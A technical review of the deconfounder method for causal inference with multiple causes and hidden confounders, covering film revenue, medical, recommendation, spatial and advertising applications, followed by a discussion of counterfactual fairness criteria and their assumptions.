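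The third column of figures shows a separate problem. When Grimmer and colleagues fitted the same Poisson factorization again with the same code, many of the estimates changed drastically. Lee's fell by at least two thirds, while Cruise's more than quadrupled. Courteney Cox now had the largest estimated effect, a factor of 15.32. Only nine of the previous top 25 actors by total contribution remained in the top 25. An analyst who fitted the model once would have no warning of this. Wang and Blei recommend measuring uncertainty by drawing many values of the substitute confounder from a single fitted model, but this does not include the variation between fits.

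The version that estimates one actor at a time had a similar problem. With the saved factor model, the largest effect was a factor of 13.49 for Jess Harnell, a voice actor in the expensive *Transformers* series. His factor fell to 2.77 when the model was refitted.

### Adjusting for budget

Grimmer and colleagues then added each film's budget to the naive regression. Most of the large estimates shrank, as the last column shows, and Lee was now estimated to less than double a film's revenue. They consider these estimates far more reasonable, though probably still too high. Baron Cohen, for example, was still estimated to multiply revenue by 6.93, but this may be partly due to chance because he appears in only ten of the films.

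Budget is exactly the kind of confounder that the deconfounder is meant to capture. A large budget pays for several well-known actors, and it also reflects the studio's belief that the film will sell. Because budget affects many casting decisions at once, single-cause confounding cannot explain the failure to capture it. If the substitute confounder had contained the budget, the deconfounder's estimates should have been close to those in the last column. Grimmer and colleagues conclude that adjusting for budget directly was necessary, contrary to Wang and Blei's advice about measured confounders that affect several causes. After Grimmer and colleagues shared their draft in July 2020, Wang and Blei posted code that adjusts for budget and running time.

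The comparison assumes that studios set the budget before they choose the cast, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that this is always true. If hiring a star raises a film's budget by more than the star's pay, the budget is partly a mediator, and the last column may understate what DiCaprio or Cruise contributes. This can explain little of the change in Lee's estimate, because a cameo adds little to a film's budget.

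Zheng and colleagues reanalysed the data to see how much hidden confounding the estimates could withstand. They kept the 327 actors with at least twenty films each, which left 2,439 films, and deliberately omitted the budget. Naive regression found significant effects for 46 actors. For all 46, the range of effects compatible with the data included zero.

They also calculated how much of the remaining variance in log revenue a hidden confounder would have to explain to eliminate each effect. The figure was 5 percent for Cruise, 14 percent for Lee and 36 percent for DiCaprio. Budget explains about 30 percent, so a hidden confounder as strong as budget could eliminate every actor's estimated effect except DiCaprio's. After allowing for sampling error, a confounder that explained less than 10 percent would be enough to eliminate any of the effects, including DiCaprio's.

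Another calculation suggests why the deconfounder failed to capture the budget. Zheng and colleagues looked for a confounder that was compatible with the data and made the actors' effects as small as possible overall. Its estimated contribution to each film's revenue had a correlation of only 0.2 with the budget. The casts therefore contained some information about the budget, but this confounder was a poor substitute for the recorded figure.

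### When one casting decision affects another

The film data also violate the assumption that no cause affects another. As Imai and Jiang pointed out with their James Bond example, the choice of one actor can influence the choice of others. A studio may sign a star first and then look for others who suit him, or a star may ask for actors he has worked with before.

A factor model can explain the resulting correlation only through a hidden variable. Some of its 50 hidden variables may then describe which actors bring others with them, and these patterns may have nothing to do with budget or genre. The predictive check cannot detect the mistake, since the model may reproduce the casts well for the wrong reason. Adjusting for such a variable can also remove part of an actor's own effect if the analyst uses a penalty or estimates one actor at a time.

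The producer's question also becomes ambiguous when one casting decision influences another. Suppose a star adds $10 million to a film's revenue and his regular co-star adds $5 million. Signing the star raises the chance that the co-star joins from 10 percent to 90 percent. With the rest of the cast held fixed, the star's effect is $10 million, but signing him raises expected revenue by $14 million, because it also raises the co-star's expected contribution by $4 million. A regression on the whole cast is meant to estimate the first figure, but a producer deciding whether to sign the star may need the second.

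Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when causes affect one another, which makes their own film example a doubtful application. Grimmer and colleagues think the same restriction rules out many other realistic uses, with genetics as a possible exception.

### Judging an estimate by its plausibility

The data do not record that Lee's cameos last only several seconds. Few people can have bought a ticket mainly to see him, so he cannot have been responsible for almost nine tenths of a film's revenue. At least one assumption behind the estimate must therefore be false, but we cannot tell which from the estimate alone. The budget adjustment suggests a missed multi-cause confounder. The popularity of Marvel's characters may also have contributed to the error, and if it affected Lee's appearances much more than those of other actors in the data, it would be close to a single-cause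 confounder. Another possible cause is the outcome model, which assumes that Lee multiplies revenue by the same factor in every film.

An error in one actor's estimate does not show that the other 900 are equally wrong. It also gives no reason to prefer naive regression, which produced the same absurd result. For most actors, common sense is little help in checking the estimate. A factor of 1.5 and a factor of 3 might both seem believable for Tom Hanks, although the difference would matter greatly to a producer.

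Believable estimates are even weaker evidence that a method works. The refitted factor model gave Lee a much smaller effect, but it also gave Courteney Cox a factor of 15.32. An analyst who looked only at Lee might have accepted the model. A method that set every actor's effect close to zero would produce no absurd numbers, but it could be wrong about every star. If analysts keep changing the model until the ranking looks right, the result will partly reflect what they already believed about the actors.

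## Correcting bias in medical records, recommendation logs, spatial data and advertisements

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers adapted the deconfounder to medical prescriptions, film ratings and hospital treatment over time. More recent work extends it to spatial data and to advertisements written by language models. In some tests, the researchers set the true effects themselves, so they could measure errors in the estimates. In others, they could check only whether a model predicted outcomes well or agreed with existing medical or scientific knowledge.

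### Prescriptions, ratings and treatment over time

In the medical deconfounder of Zhang and colleagues, the causes are the drugs in each patient's electronic health record. Socioeconomic status is a possible hidden confounder because it can affect both a patient's prescriptions and their recovery. The method follows the usual deconfounder steps and assumes that no unmeasured confounder affects only one drug. This assumption is strong in medicine, because a doctor may choose a drug based on a test result that matters only for that drug.

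Besides the simulations that Grimmer and colleagues reran, Zhang and colleagues studied two sets of real records. The drugs that their method identified as effective matched the medical literature better than those identified by classical methods. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with known effects, because estimates of very different sizes can all agree with a published finding that a drug is effective. The literature also cannot confirm an estimate for a drug that nobody has studied well, and doctors would most need the method for such drugs.

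Wang, Liang, Charlin and Blei applied the idea to recommendations in *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018). Here the causes are the films a user has watched, and the outcomes are the user's ratings. Taste is a hidden confounder, because a horror fan watches more horror films and also rates them more highly. A system that learns from such ratings may overestimate how much other people would like these films. The factor model predicts which films each user watches, and a second model predicts the ratings:

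rating of film i by user u = θᵤ·βᵢ + γᵤ·âᵤᵢ + noise

θᵤ stands for the user's preferences and βᵢ for the film's attributes. The reconstructed cause âᵤᵢ measures how likely the user was to watch the film.

A user's rating of one film should not depend much on which other films the user has seen. The other films can therefore serve as measurements of taste without being treatments, which avoids part of the conflict that D'Amour identified. The four researchers reported that their recommendations were better than those of standard models, and that their accuracy was more stable when they changed the mix of films in the test set. But these results concern only prediction, and âᵤᵢ could improve predictions merely by adding information about a user's habits.

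*Time Series Deconfounder* (Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) extends the method to patients who receive several treatments repeatedly. The hidden confounder might be an illness missing from the records. Successive treatments affect one another, which the original method does not allow, so Bica and colleagues require only that treatments given at the same time be independent once the model accounts for the patient's history. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of that history, infers a new substitute confounder at each step. Because the substitute comes from earlier records, a flexible enough regression on the same records could make the same adjustment.

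They tested the method on simulated patients, for whom the treatment effects were known, and on intensive-care records, for which they could check predictions only against the outcomes that actually occurred. The method needs at least two treatments at each time step. Hatt and Feuerriegel removed this requirement in *Sequential deconfounding for causal inference with unobserved confounders* (2024) by treating successive doses of a single treatment as the multiple causes.

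### Neighbouring places as multiple causes

*Spatial Deconfounder* also needs only one kind of treatment. It divides a map into cells and treats a cell's own exposure and its neighbours' exposures as separate causes. Each cell has nine causes if the neighbourhood extends one cell in every direction, and 25 if it extends two. In the main example, a cell counts as exposed if fine-particle pollution exceeds 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and the outcome is the death rate from respiratory and cardiovascular disease. Humidity is a possible hidden confounder, since it varies smoothly across the country and may affect both pollution and the death rate.

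Pollution drifts, so exposure in one cell may also harm people in neighbouring cells. SUTVA rules out such interference, but this method estimates it. The **direct effect** is the change in a cell's outcome when only its own exposure changes, and the **spillover effect** is the change when only its neighbours' exposures change.

The factor model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. One infers Z for each cell from the exposures and measured covariates in its neighbourhood. The other predicts the cell's exposure from Z and the covariates. A prior discourages large differences in Z between adjacent cells, because Z is meant to represent a smooth field.

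The identification theorem rests on five main assumptions:

1. A cell's outcome depends only on exposures within the chosen neighbourhood.
2. Every combination of exposures is possible whatever the measured covariates are.
3. The data include every confounder that acts on a single cell, and all other confounding comes from a shared spatial field.
4. Some function of the exposures and covariates makes the exposures ignorable, and the fitted Z converges to it.
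5. Z is piecewise constant, and the exposures and Z make separate contributions to the outcome that add up.

The fourth assumption is a form of pinpointing. It is hard to satisfy here because nine yes-or-no exposures have only 512 possible patterns, and the pattern and covariates together must determine the exact value of Z. Pinpointing also conflicts with overlap, so the theorem includes the fifth assumption, which comes from Wang and Blei's Theorem 6.

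The proof borrowed in *Spatial Deconfounder* does not fit the paper's setting well. It relies on slopes, but every exposure in the paper is either 0 or 1, so the data contain no slopes. The paper does not include Wang and Blei's separate condition for such causes. It acknowledges that different substitute confounders may fit the same exposures, and argues that smoothness makes the right one easier to recover but does not guarantee its recovery.

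### Spatial tests with known effects

The researchers kept the real exposures and covariates but simulated the outcomes so that the true effects would be known. They fitted machine-learning models to the real outcomes, used these models to generate outcomes under any pattern of exposure, and then hid one influential covariate. The table shows the average absolute bias over ten runs, in standard deviations of the outcome. "Without Z" means the same type of outcome model without a substitute confounder. The spline model without Z uses the average exposure of the neighbours.

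| Effect studied, hidden variable and outcome model | Direct effect, with Z | Direct effect, without Z | Spillover, with Z | Spillover, without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles on deaths, humidity, spline | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sulfate on particles, organic carbon, spline | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Particles on deaths, population density, neural network | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
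| Sulfate on particles, ammonium, neural network | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

With the spline model, the substitute confounder lowered the bias of the direct effect in seven of eight settings and left it unchanged in one, and it lowered the bias of the spillover effect in six. With the neural network and a neighbourhood of the correct size, the bias of the direct effect was unchanged in three settings and higher in five, while the bias of the spillover effect was lower in four and higher in two. Many of these differences are within the margins of error. The paper's statement that the substitute generally improves on the plain network therefore has some support for spillovers but little for direct effects.

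Older methods sometimes did even better. In the second row's setting, a spatial Durbin model (a regression that includes neighbours' covariates) had a bias of 0.00 for the direct effect and 0.02 for the spillover.

In one test, the researchers deliberately violated the fifth assumption by making the strength of the spillover depend on the hidden confounder. The biases rose from 0.02 for both effects to 0.37 for the direct effect and 0.85 for the spillover. Every other method also did badly. The predictive score was still 0.51 because the failure was in the outcome model.

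Another test added a localized confounder around randomly chosen cells. When these centres made up 10 percent of cells, the direct bias was 0.04. At 30 percent it was 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the spline model alone. The predictive score was again 0.51. The paper calls this a single-cause confounder, but its strength one cell away from a centre is 61 percent of the peak. A confounder confined to one cell would affect the neighbours' exposures even less.

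### Sea ice and a rival method

The researchers also applied the spatial deconfounder to Arctic data, where nobody knows the true effect. They estimated how sea ice would respond to a 5 percent fall in downward heat radiation over two Arctic seas. Earlier experiments with a climate model had found that such a change alters ice cover by about 3 to 4 percent over the year and 5 to 7 percent in summer. The deconfounder predicted increases of 1.5 percent over the year and 5 percent in summer. The plain neural network predicted an increase of 0.3 percent over the year and a decrease of 0.7 percent in summer. The deconfounder came closer to the climate model's results, which are themselves only estimates, but its annual figure was at most half as large.

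*Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* separately compares methods on two simulated data sets with known outcomes. Both use a grid of 28 by 28 cells over 5,000 time steps, with one hidden confounder in the first and two in the second. The researchers multiplied the treatment by 1.5 in one block of cells and compared each method's predictions with the simulated outcomes. The figures are standardized root mean squared errors.

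| Method | First data set, whole grid | First data set, changed block | Second data set, whole grid | Second data set, changed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.096 |
| Spatial deconfounder | 0.341 | 0.304 | 0.099 | 0.027 |
| Proximal method | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.069 | 0.066 |

On the first data set, the spatial deconfounder's error over the whole grid was ten times that of a network with no adjustment for hidden confounding. On the second, it was the most accurate method in the changed block. The test is outside the method's original scope because the treatment is continuous and its effects develop over time, two extensions that *Spatial Deconfounder* leaves to future work.

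The proximal paper criticizes deconfounder methods for needing restrictive extra conditions, such as the absence of single-cause confounders. It says spatial versions also need smoothness and separability. The paper's alternative requires two proxies for the hidden confounder U. The first proxy must be unrelated to the outcome given U, the treatment and the covariates. The second must be unrelated to the treatment and the first proxy given U and the covariates. The first must also satisfy a completeness condition, which the paper says will probably become less reliable as neighbourhoods grow. It also warns that predictions may be unreliable for treatments far outside the observed range.

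In theory, these proxies are separate from the treatment, which avoids the conflict D'Amour identified. In practice, the method learns the first proxy from the treatments and covariates, and the second from the outcomes and covariates. Because U is unobserved, the method penalizes any relationship between the second proxy and the treatment given the covariates alone. But a good proxy for U should be related to the treatment until the analyst accounts for U, so the penalty may remove the information the proxy is supposed to carry. The method's good results on simulated data do not show that the learned proxies meet the theorem's conditions.

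### Labels for advertisements that a language model writes

*Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (You, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) studies 29,177 posts advertising face make-up on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. For each post, marketing experts chose from 72 labels, such as "oil control" or "dating-ready", and a language model wrote text to match. The labels are the causes, and the numbers of likes, comments and saves are the outcomes. Campaign budget is a possible hidden confounder, because it may influence the choice of many labels and also increase likes.

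The D-VAE method first fits a version of probabilistic principal component analysis with 12 hidden factors to the labels. A neural network then uses the inferred factors, the labels, measured covariates and a language model's numerical representation of the text to predict how engagement would change under other labels. The covariates include the brand's popularity and the number of followers of the account that posted the advertisement.

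Two features of this design are hard to reconcile with the theory of the deconfounder:

- **Influences among labels.** The deconfounder assumes that causes do not affect one another, but the neural network contains a layer of directed influences from some labels to others.
- **Adjustment for the text.** Readers never see the labels, so the labels' whole effect passes through the text, which is a mediator. The linear version of the model adjusts only for the part of the text that the labels do not predict. But the paper's first theorem conditions on the full representation of the text, which could remove the effect it is supposed to identify.

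You and colleagues do not assume that single-cause confounders are absent. A cartoon character's popularity, for instance, might affect only the label for co-branded products. Instead, they assume that shared confounders dominate and that each label still varies once the confounders, text and covariates are given. They then derive a limit on the combined error in the labels' effects, which holds with high probability:

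error ≤ A₀ × (1 + √(M/n + M/K))

M is the number of hidden factors, n the number of advertisements, K the number of labels, and A₀ a constant. The 1 in the brackets allows for single-cause confounding and does not shrink with more data. For this data set, the expression in brackets is 1.409, and with an unlimited number of advertisements it would still be 1.408. You and colleagues put the whole limit at 0.243, three times the mean effect of 0.081 that they used to calibrate it. The limit is therefore too loose to establish that a typical label has any effect.

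They consider the remaining bias small because a sensitivity analysis gave a range only 0.033 wide. For that analysis, they inferred the likely strength of single-cause confounding from the shared factors they had estimated, but it is impossible to confirm from the labels alone that the two are linked.

### Three kinds of evidence from the advertising study

The factor model had a predictive score of 0.72 on held-out labels. You and colleagues conclude that it captures shared confounding, although the score concerns only the labels. On held-out advertisements, the full method predicted engagement with a mean squared error of 0.0330, compared with 0.0339 without the deconfounder. A version without the layer of influences among labels had the lowest error, 0.0302. You and colleagues reject that version because changing a label in it seldom changed the text as intended. They accept that accurate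 prediction does not prove a causal model right.

They also ran a small randomized experiment. For 30 advertisements, D-VAE, a panel of experts, and a simpler model without the deconfounder each changed up to five labels. The same language model wrote texts from these three sets of labels and from the original labels. The researchers randomly assigned each of 120 platform users to one of the four sets of texts. D-VAE's versions received 32.7 percent more likes, comments and saves in total than those with the original labels (p = 0.0053), and did about as well as the experts' versions.

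Random assignment makes this good evidence that D-VAE's recommended sets of labels worked better than the original ones. The experiment does not test the estimated effect of any single label, and it gives little information about how much the deconfounder contributed. The simpler model's versions did not significantly outperform the originals, but You and colleagues report no direct comparison between the two models, and a difference in significance does not establish that the models differ.

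To test the method on data with known effects, they used 4,000 biographies of fictional politicians written by a language model. The causes were five attributes, such as military experience, identified from keywords. They simulated voters' evaluations using effects they had chosen, three shared confounders and, in some scenarios, a confounder that affected military experience but none of the other attributes. The main comparison was with GenAI-Powered Inference, which also uses a language model's representation of the text but has no factor model of the causes. The table compares the two methods over 50 runs of each scenario. Coverage is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

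| Strength of the single-cause confounder | Reduction in bias with D-VAE | Coverage, D-VAE | Coverage, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 52% | 32% |
| Weak | 23.6% | 36% | 32% |
| Equal to the shared confounders | 17.3% | 32% | 52% |
| Twice the shared confounders | 34.6% | 72% | 60% |

D-VAE had lower average bias than every other method, including ordinary regression, in every scenario. But its intervals, which should have missed the true effect in 5 percent of cases, missed it in 28 to 68 percent. A company that relied on such intervals to set prices or choose labels would be far too confident in the estimated effects.

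The lower bias may not come from the factor model either. You et al. constructed the shared confounders from features of the biographies, such as their length and references to community service. D-VAE receives a detailed representation of the same text, so it could recover much of the confounding directly from the wording. The simulation did not test D-VAE without the factor model, a comparison that would have shown how much the pattern of causes contributed.

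## What removing the influence of a sensitive attribute requires

The deconfounder estimates the effects of several observed variables by inferring a hidden variable from them. Researchers in fair prediction also infer hidden variables, but they do it to base predictions on something that a **sensitive attribute**, such as race, sex or insurance status, has not influenced. The Parity Medical Deconfounder, which its developers tested on hospital records, combines the two ideas.

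An analyst may want to estimate the effects of drugs despite hidden confounders, find a hidden variable that is independent of patients' race, or make predictions that are equally accurate for patients of every race. These aims are easy to confuse, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. If race is itself a confounder, a substitute confounder that reflects race is useful for estimating effects but unsuitable for fair prediction. A predictor can also be equally accurate for two groups while relying heavily on the attribute that distinguishes them.

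### Demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness

Write S for the sensitive attribute, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. **Demographic parity** requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group:

P(Ŷ | S=0) = P(Ŷ | S=1)

**Equalized odds** requires this only among people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ | Y=y, S=0) = P(Ŷ | Y=y, S=1), for every y

For yes-or-no predictions, equalized odds means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so it is the closest of these criteria to equal accuracy.

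Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants in each of two groups, and 60 in the first group but only 30 in the second would repay. If the bank forecasts repayment perfectly, it approves exactly those people. This satisfies equalized odds, because the bank makes no mistakes in either group, but it violates demographic parity. If the bank instead approves the best 45 applicants in each group, it satisfies demographic parity but violates equalized odds, because it refuses 15 of the 60 applicants who would repay in the first group and none of the 30 in the second.

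Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion for individuals. **Counterfactual fairness** requires that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution if the person had belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(s) = y | X=x, S=s) = P(Ŷ(s′) = y | X=x, S=s)

Here X stands for the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ(s′) is what the prediction would have been if the attribute had been s′. To calculate Ŷ(s′), the analyst infers the person's hidden background variables from x and s, changes the attribute to s′, and works out the features and prediction that would follow. This requires a causal model. The bank's figures do not show whether either lending policy is counterfactually fair, because they do not show why the repayment rates differ.

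A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Leaving the attribute out of the data is not enough. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that used colour alone would overcharge them. In a linear model, adding race to the regression corrects this, because the insurer can then subtract the part of the preference due to race and keep the part due to aggression.

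Enforcing one fairness criterion may do little to satisfy another. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports that methods that enforce group fairness barely improved counterfactual fairness in tests on two datasets of face photographs.

### Predicting law school grades from inferred knowledge

Kusner and colleagues applied their criterion to a survey of 21,790 American law students. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first year of law school (FYA) from the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They believed that race and sex had biased all three, so they could not use any of the recorded results directly. Instead, they assumed a hidden variable K, which they called knowledge:

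K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + r₁·race + s₁·sex, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂·race + s₂·sex))

FYA ~ Normal(w₃K + r₃·race + s₃·sex, 1)

This is a factor model with race and sex added. Kusner and colleagues inferred K for each student and predicted first-year grades from K alone. They also tried a version with stronger assumptions, in which they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex and used only the residuals to predict first-year grades.

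| Predictor | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT only | 0.894 |
| What remains of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge K | 0.929 |

Using K alone raised the error by about 6 percent. To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their model was true and simulated the results each student would have had with a different race or sex. The model that used all the features made different predictions when race changed, but its predictions hardly changed with sex, because the fitted effects of sex on GPA and LSAT were very small.

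The predictor based on K passes such a test by construction. Its fairness outside the simulation depends on the assumption, in the first line of the model, that K has the same distribution in every group. The model therefore attributes every average difference in results between groups to the effect of race or sex on the results, rather than to differences in knowledge.

### Test scores that carry the attribute

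A simpler example shows what this assumption does. Suppose each student takes many tests, and each score is

score = Z + 2S + noise

where Z is ability and S is 0 or 1. The two groups are equally large, Z has mean 0 and variance 1 in both, and the noise is independent from test to test. The tests thus give everyone with S = 1 an advantage of 2 points that has nothing to do with ability.

An analyst who fits a factor model to the scores alone will infer Z + 2S. This sum accounts for all the correlation among the scores, so the model fits well and can pass a predictive check. But half the variance of Z + 2S comes from S, and it averages 2 points higher in the favoured group. A prediction based on it would reproduce the bias of the tests.

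The same number is a good substitute confounder for estimating effects. Suppose employers see the scores and pay people partly according to them, while Z and S also affect pay in other ways. Among people with the same Z + 2S, the scores differ only by noise, which is unrelated to ability or group. The deconfounder requires exactly this, so the analyst has no reason to remove S from the number.

To recover Z, she can include S in the model. The average score is 2 points higher when S = 1, so she subtracts 2 points from the scores in that group. A student with S = 1 and an average score of 3 then has the same inferred ability, 1, as a student with S = 0 and an average score of 1. The subtraction is correct because Z and S are independent.

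Now suppose that average ability also differs, and is 1 point higher in the group with S = 1. The scores show only the total gap of 3 points. A model that assumes independence attributes all 3 to S and subtracts them, so it infers an ability of 0 for the student whose ability is 1. Every division of the gap fits the scores equally well:

| Effect of S on each score | Difference in average ability | Inferred ability of a student with S = 1 and an average score of 3 |
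|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |

More students or more tests of the same kind would not help, because the data determine a total but not its parts, much as in the problem behind D'Amour's impossibility theorem. Outside knowledge can separate the parts. If the analyst knew that one further test was free of bias, the gap on that test would be the difference in ability, just as a cause known to have no effect shows how strong the confounding is. If she saw only that the gap was smaller on one test than on the others, she would know that the tests differ in bias, but not which of them, if any, has none.

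### Why independence is not the same as fairness

In the last case, the model infers Z − S. This variable is independent of S, so predictions based on it satisfy demographic parity. Whether they are counterfactually fair depends on why ability differs.

Suppose S affects ability, for example through the schools that students attend. If a student's S changed from 0 to 1, the student's ability would rise by 1 and the scores by 3. After subtracting 3, the model would infer the same value as before, so the prediction is counterfactually fair. A prediction based on true ability would not be counterfactually fair, because it would change with S.

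Suppose instead that S is insurance status, and that family income affects both insurance and ability. Changing a student's insurance would raise the scores by 2 without changing ability. After subtracting 3, the model would infer a value 1 point lower. The prediction based on Z − S is then unfair, and the one based on true ability is fair. The scores are identical in the two cases, so the analyst needs to know how the difference in ability arose.

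Kusner and colleagues say that forcing a hidden variable to have the same distribution in every group is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. They also acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not fully verify the structural equations behind a counterfactual, because infinitely many sets of equations are compatible with the same distribution.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) state the necessary assumptions explicitly in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They assume that ability is independent of the attribute and that ability is an exact function of the features and the attribute. The second assumption is close to pinpointing. Under their causal model, counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among people of the same ability.

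Their results for Black and white students in the law school data depended heavily on how they inferred ability. They measured the gap between the two groups as a squared distance between their distributions of predictions. When they inferred ability with a structural model like that of Kusner and colleagues, a predictor based on that inferred ability alone had 0.15 percent of the gap of an ordinary predictor. When they used a variational autoencoder instead, 69 percent of the gap remained. The predictor's error was 8.6 percent higher than the ordinary predictor's with the structural model, but only 0.3 percent higher with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's variable probably still contained much of the information about race. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that bias can then persist even if predictions are equal at each level of inferred ability.

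### Deciding which influences to remove

Even an analyst who knew how the gap of 3 points arose would have to decide what to do about it. If unequal schools caused the difference in ability, a university choosing students for an advanced course might want to take ability as it is, but a scholarship fund meant to offset unequal schooling might not. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form removes everything the attribute affects. Path-specific versions let the analyst keep influences she considers legitimate, but she has to specify them.

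Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, observe that the same variable, such as education or occupation, can count as a legitimate mediator in one analysis and as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. They distinguish this moral disagreement from uncertainty about hidden confounders and about the direction of causation. Better data may reduce both kinds of uncertainty, but cannot determine which influences a university ought to accept.

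The choice can reverse a verdict. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a score above 5 out of 10. Rho and colleagues divide such a gap into three parts:

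- **The direct effect** is the change in the score if the attribute changed and everything between it and the score stayed the same.
- **The indirect effect** passes through mediators, such as a criminal record.
- **The spurious effect** comes from common causes of the attribute and the score, such as the neighbourhood where someone lives.

They used an algorithm to infer a causal graph from the data and refined it with background assumptions. The final graph had no path from race to the score, either direct or through prior convictions or the severity of the charge, so the direct and indirect effects of race were zero and COMPAS satisfied counterfactual fairness. The spurious effect accounted for the whole gap, between 23 and 28 percentage points. Rho and colleagues argue that this effect should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score.

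The verdict depends on the graph as well as the criterion. If race affects how readily the police arrest people, the graph should have an arrow from race to prior convictions, and the indirect effect may not be zero. When Zanna and colleagues used three algorithms to infer causal graphs from the same census data on income, pathways relevant to fairness appeared in some graphs but were missing or unresolved in others.

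Some critics doubt that it makes sense to treat race or sex as a cause. Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race in a model is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which are possible in practice. For example, randomly assigning names to job applications changes the race that employers perceive. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) revisits the law school data using counterfactuals that do not rely on intervening on race, and concludes that the choice between the two kinds of counterfactual can affect which models count as fair.

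### Measuring unfairness under hidden confounding

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, asked how unfair a predictor becomes if its causal model leaves out a hidden confounder. In their model of the law school data, race affects GPA and LSAT, GPA also affects LSAT, and an error term for each result stands for everything else. They used the following procedure:

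1. Fit the model with independent error terms, compute both terms for every student, and train a predictor on them.
2. Fit a second model in which the error terms have a chosen correlation p, as they would if motivation affected both results.
3. Use the second model to work out the GPA and LSAT each student would have had as a member of the other racial group.
4. Compute the error terms of these hypothetical results with the first model, and apply the predictor to them.
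5. Average the squared differences between the real and hypothetical predictions.

They call the result counterfactual unfairness. It is zero if the predictor is counterfactually fair under the second model. The data do not determine p, so they calculated the unfairness for a range of values and left it to experts to judge which values are plausible.

Unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations did less harm than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues found a similar curve in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work. This model had three error terms, and they searched for the most harmful set of correlations within a given limit.

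In both studies, unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors, whether or not those predictors used race. But the studies calculated the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, as the average squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's. This includes differences unrelated to race, so the figures are not directly comparable.

It is also doubtful that the curves measure the effect of confounding. Suppose S raises GPA by 1 point, motivation raises GPA and LSAT equally, and neither S nor GPA affects LSAT. A regression of LSAT on GPA and S would give GPA a coefficient of 1 and S a coefficient of -1, though neither affects LSAT. If S changed from 0 to 1, GPA would rise by 1 and the two mistakes would cancel, so both error terms would stay the same, and so would the prediction.

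This cancellation happens at any correlation if race is unrelated to the error terms and the regressions are flexible enough and have no penalty, but Kilbertus and colleagues used a penalty. They suspect that the first rise in the curve comes from a slightly wrong model and the last from numerical instability. The way they fitted the models may therefore account for much of the measured unfairness.

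Confounding between the attribute and the features does not cancel in this way. In the example where family income affects both insurance status and ability, the inferred ability changes by 1 when S changes. A predictor equal to the inferred ability therefore has a counterfactual unfairness of 1, which the scores do not show.

### Bounding unfairness when the attribute is confounded

*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows a hidden confounder to link the sensitive attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the measured confounders. Its framework places separate limits on the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and does not test counterfactual fairness.

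The analyst chooses a number Γ of at least 1, which limits how far the distribution of the hidden confounder among a group's actual members can differ from its distribution if everyone were assigned to that group. A Γ of 1 allows no difference. If half of all otherwise similar people belong to the group, a Γ of 2 means that any value of the confounder can be at most a third more or less common among members than it would be if everyone were assigned to the group. Schröder and colleagues derive formulas for the largest and smallest values that each effect could have within this limit. They then train a neural network to predict as accurately as possible while keeping the worst case for each effect below a threshold.

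They tested this on simulated data with a hidden confounder of the attribute and the outcome. The table shows the average lower and upper limits over five runs:

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fairness constraint that ignores hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fairness constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

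The spurious effect was close to zero throughout. Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from having a fairness constraint at all. Constraining the worst case made more difference to the direct effect, but the limits for the model that ignored hidden confounding varied between runs by about as much.

Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders. The unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the constrained network predicted similar lengths for both. This does not confirm that the constrained network removed the right influences, because nobody knows the true effects in these data, and a method that only enforced demographic parity would also produce similar average sentences.

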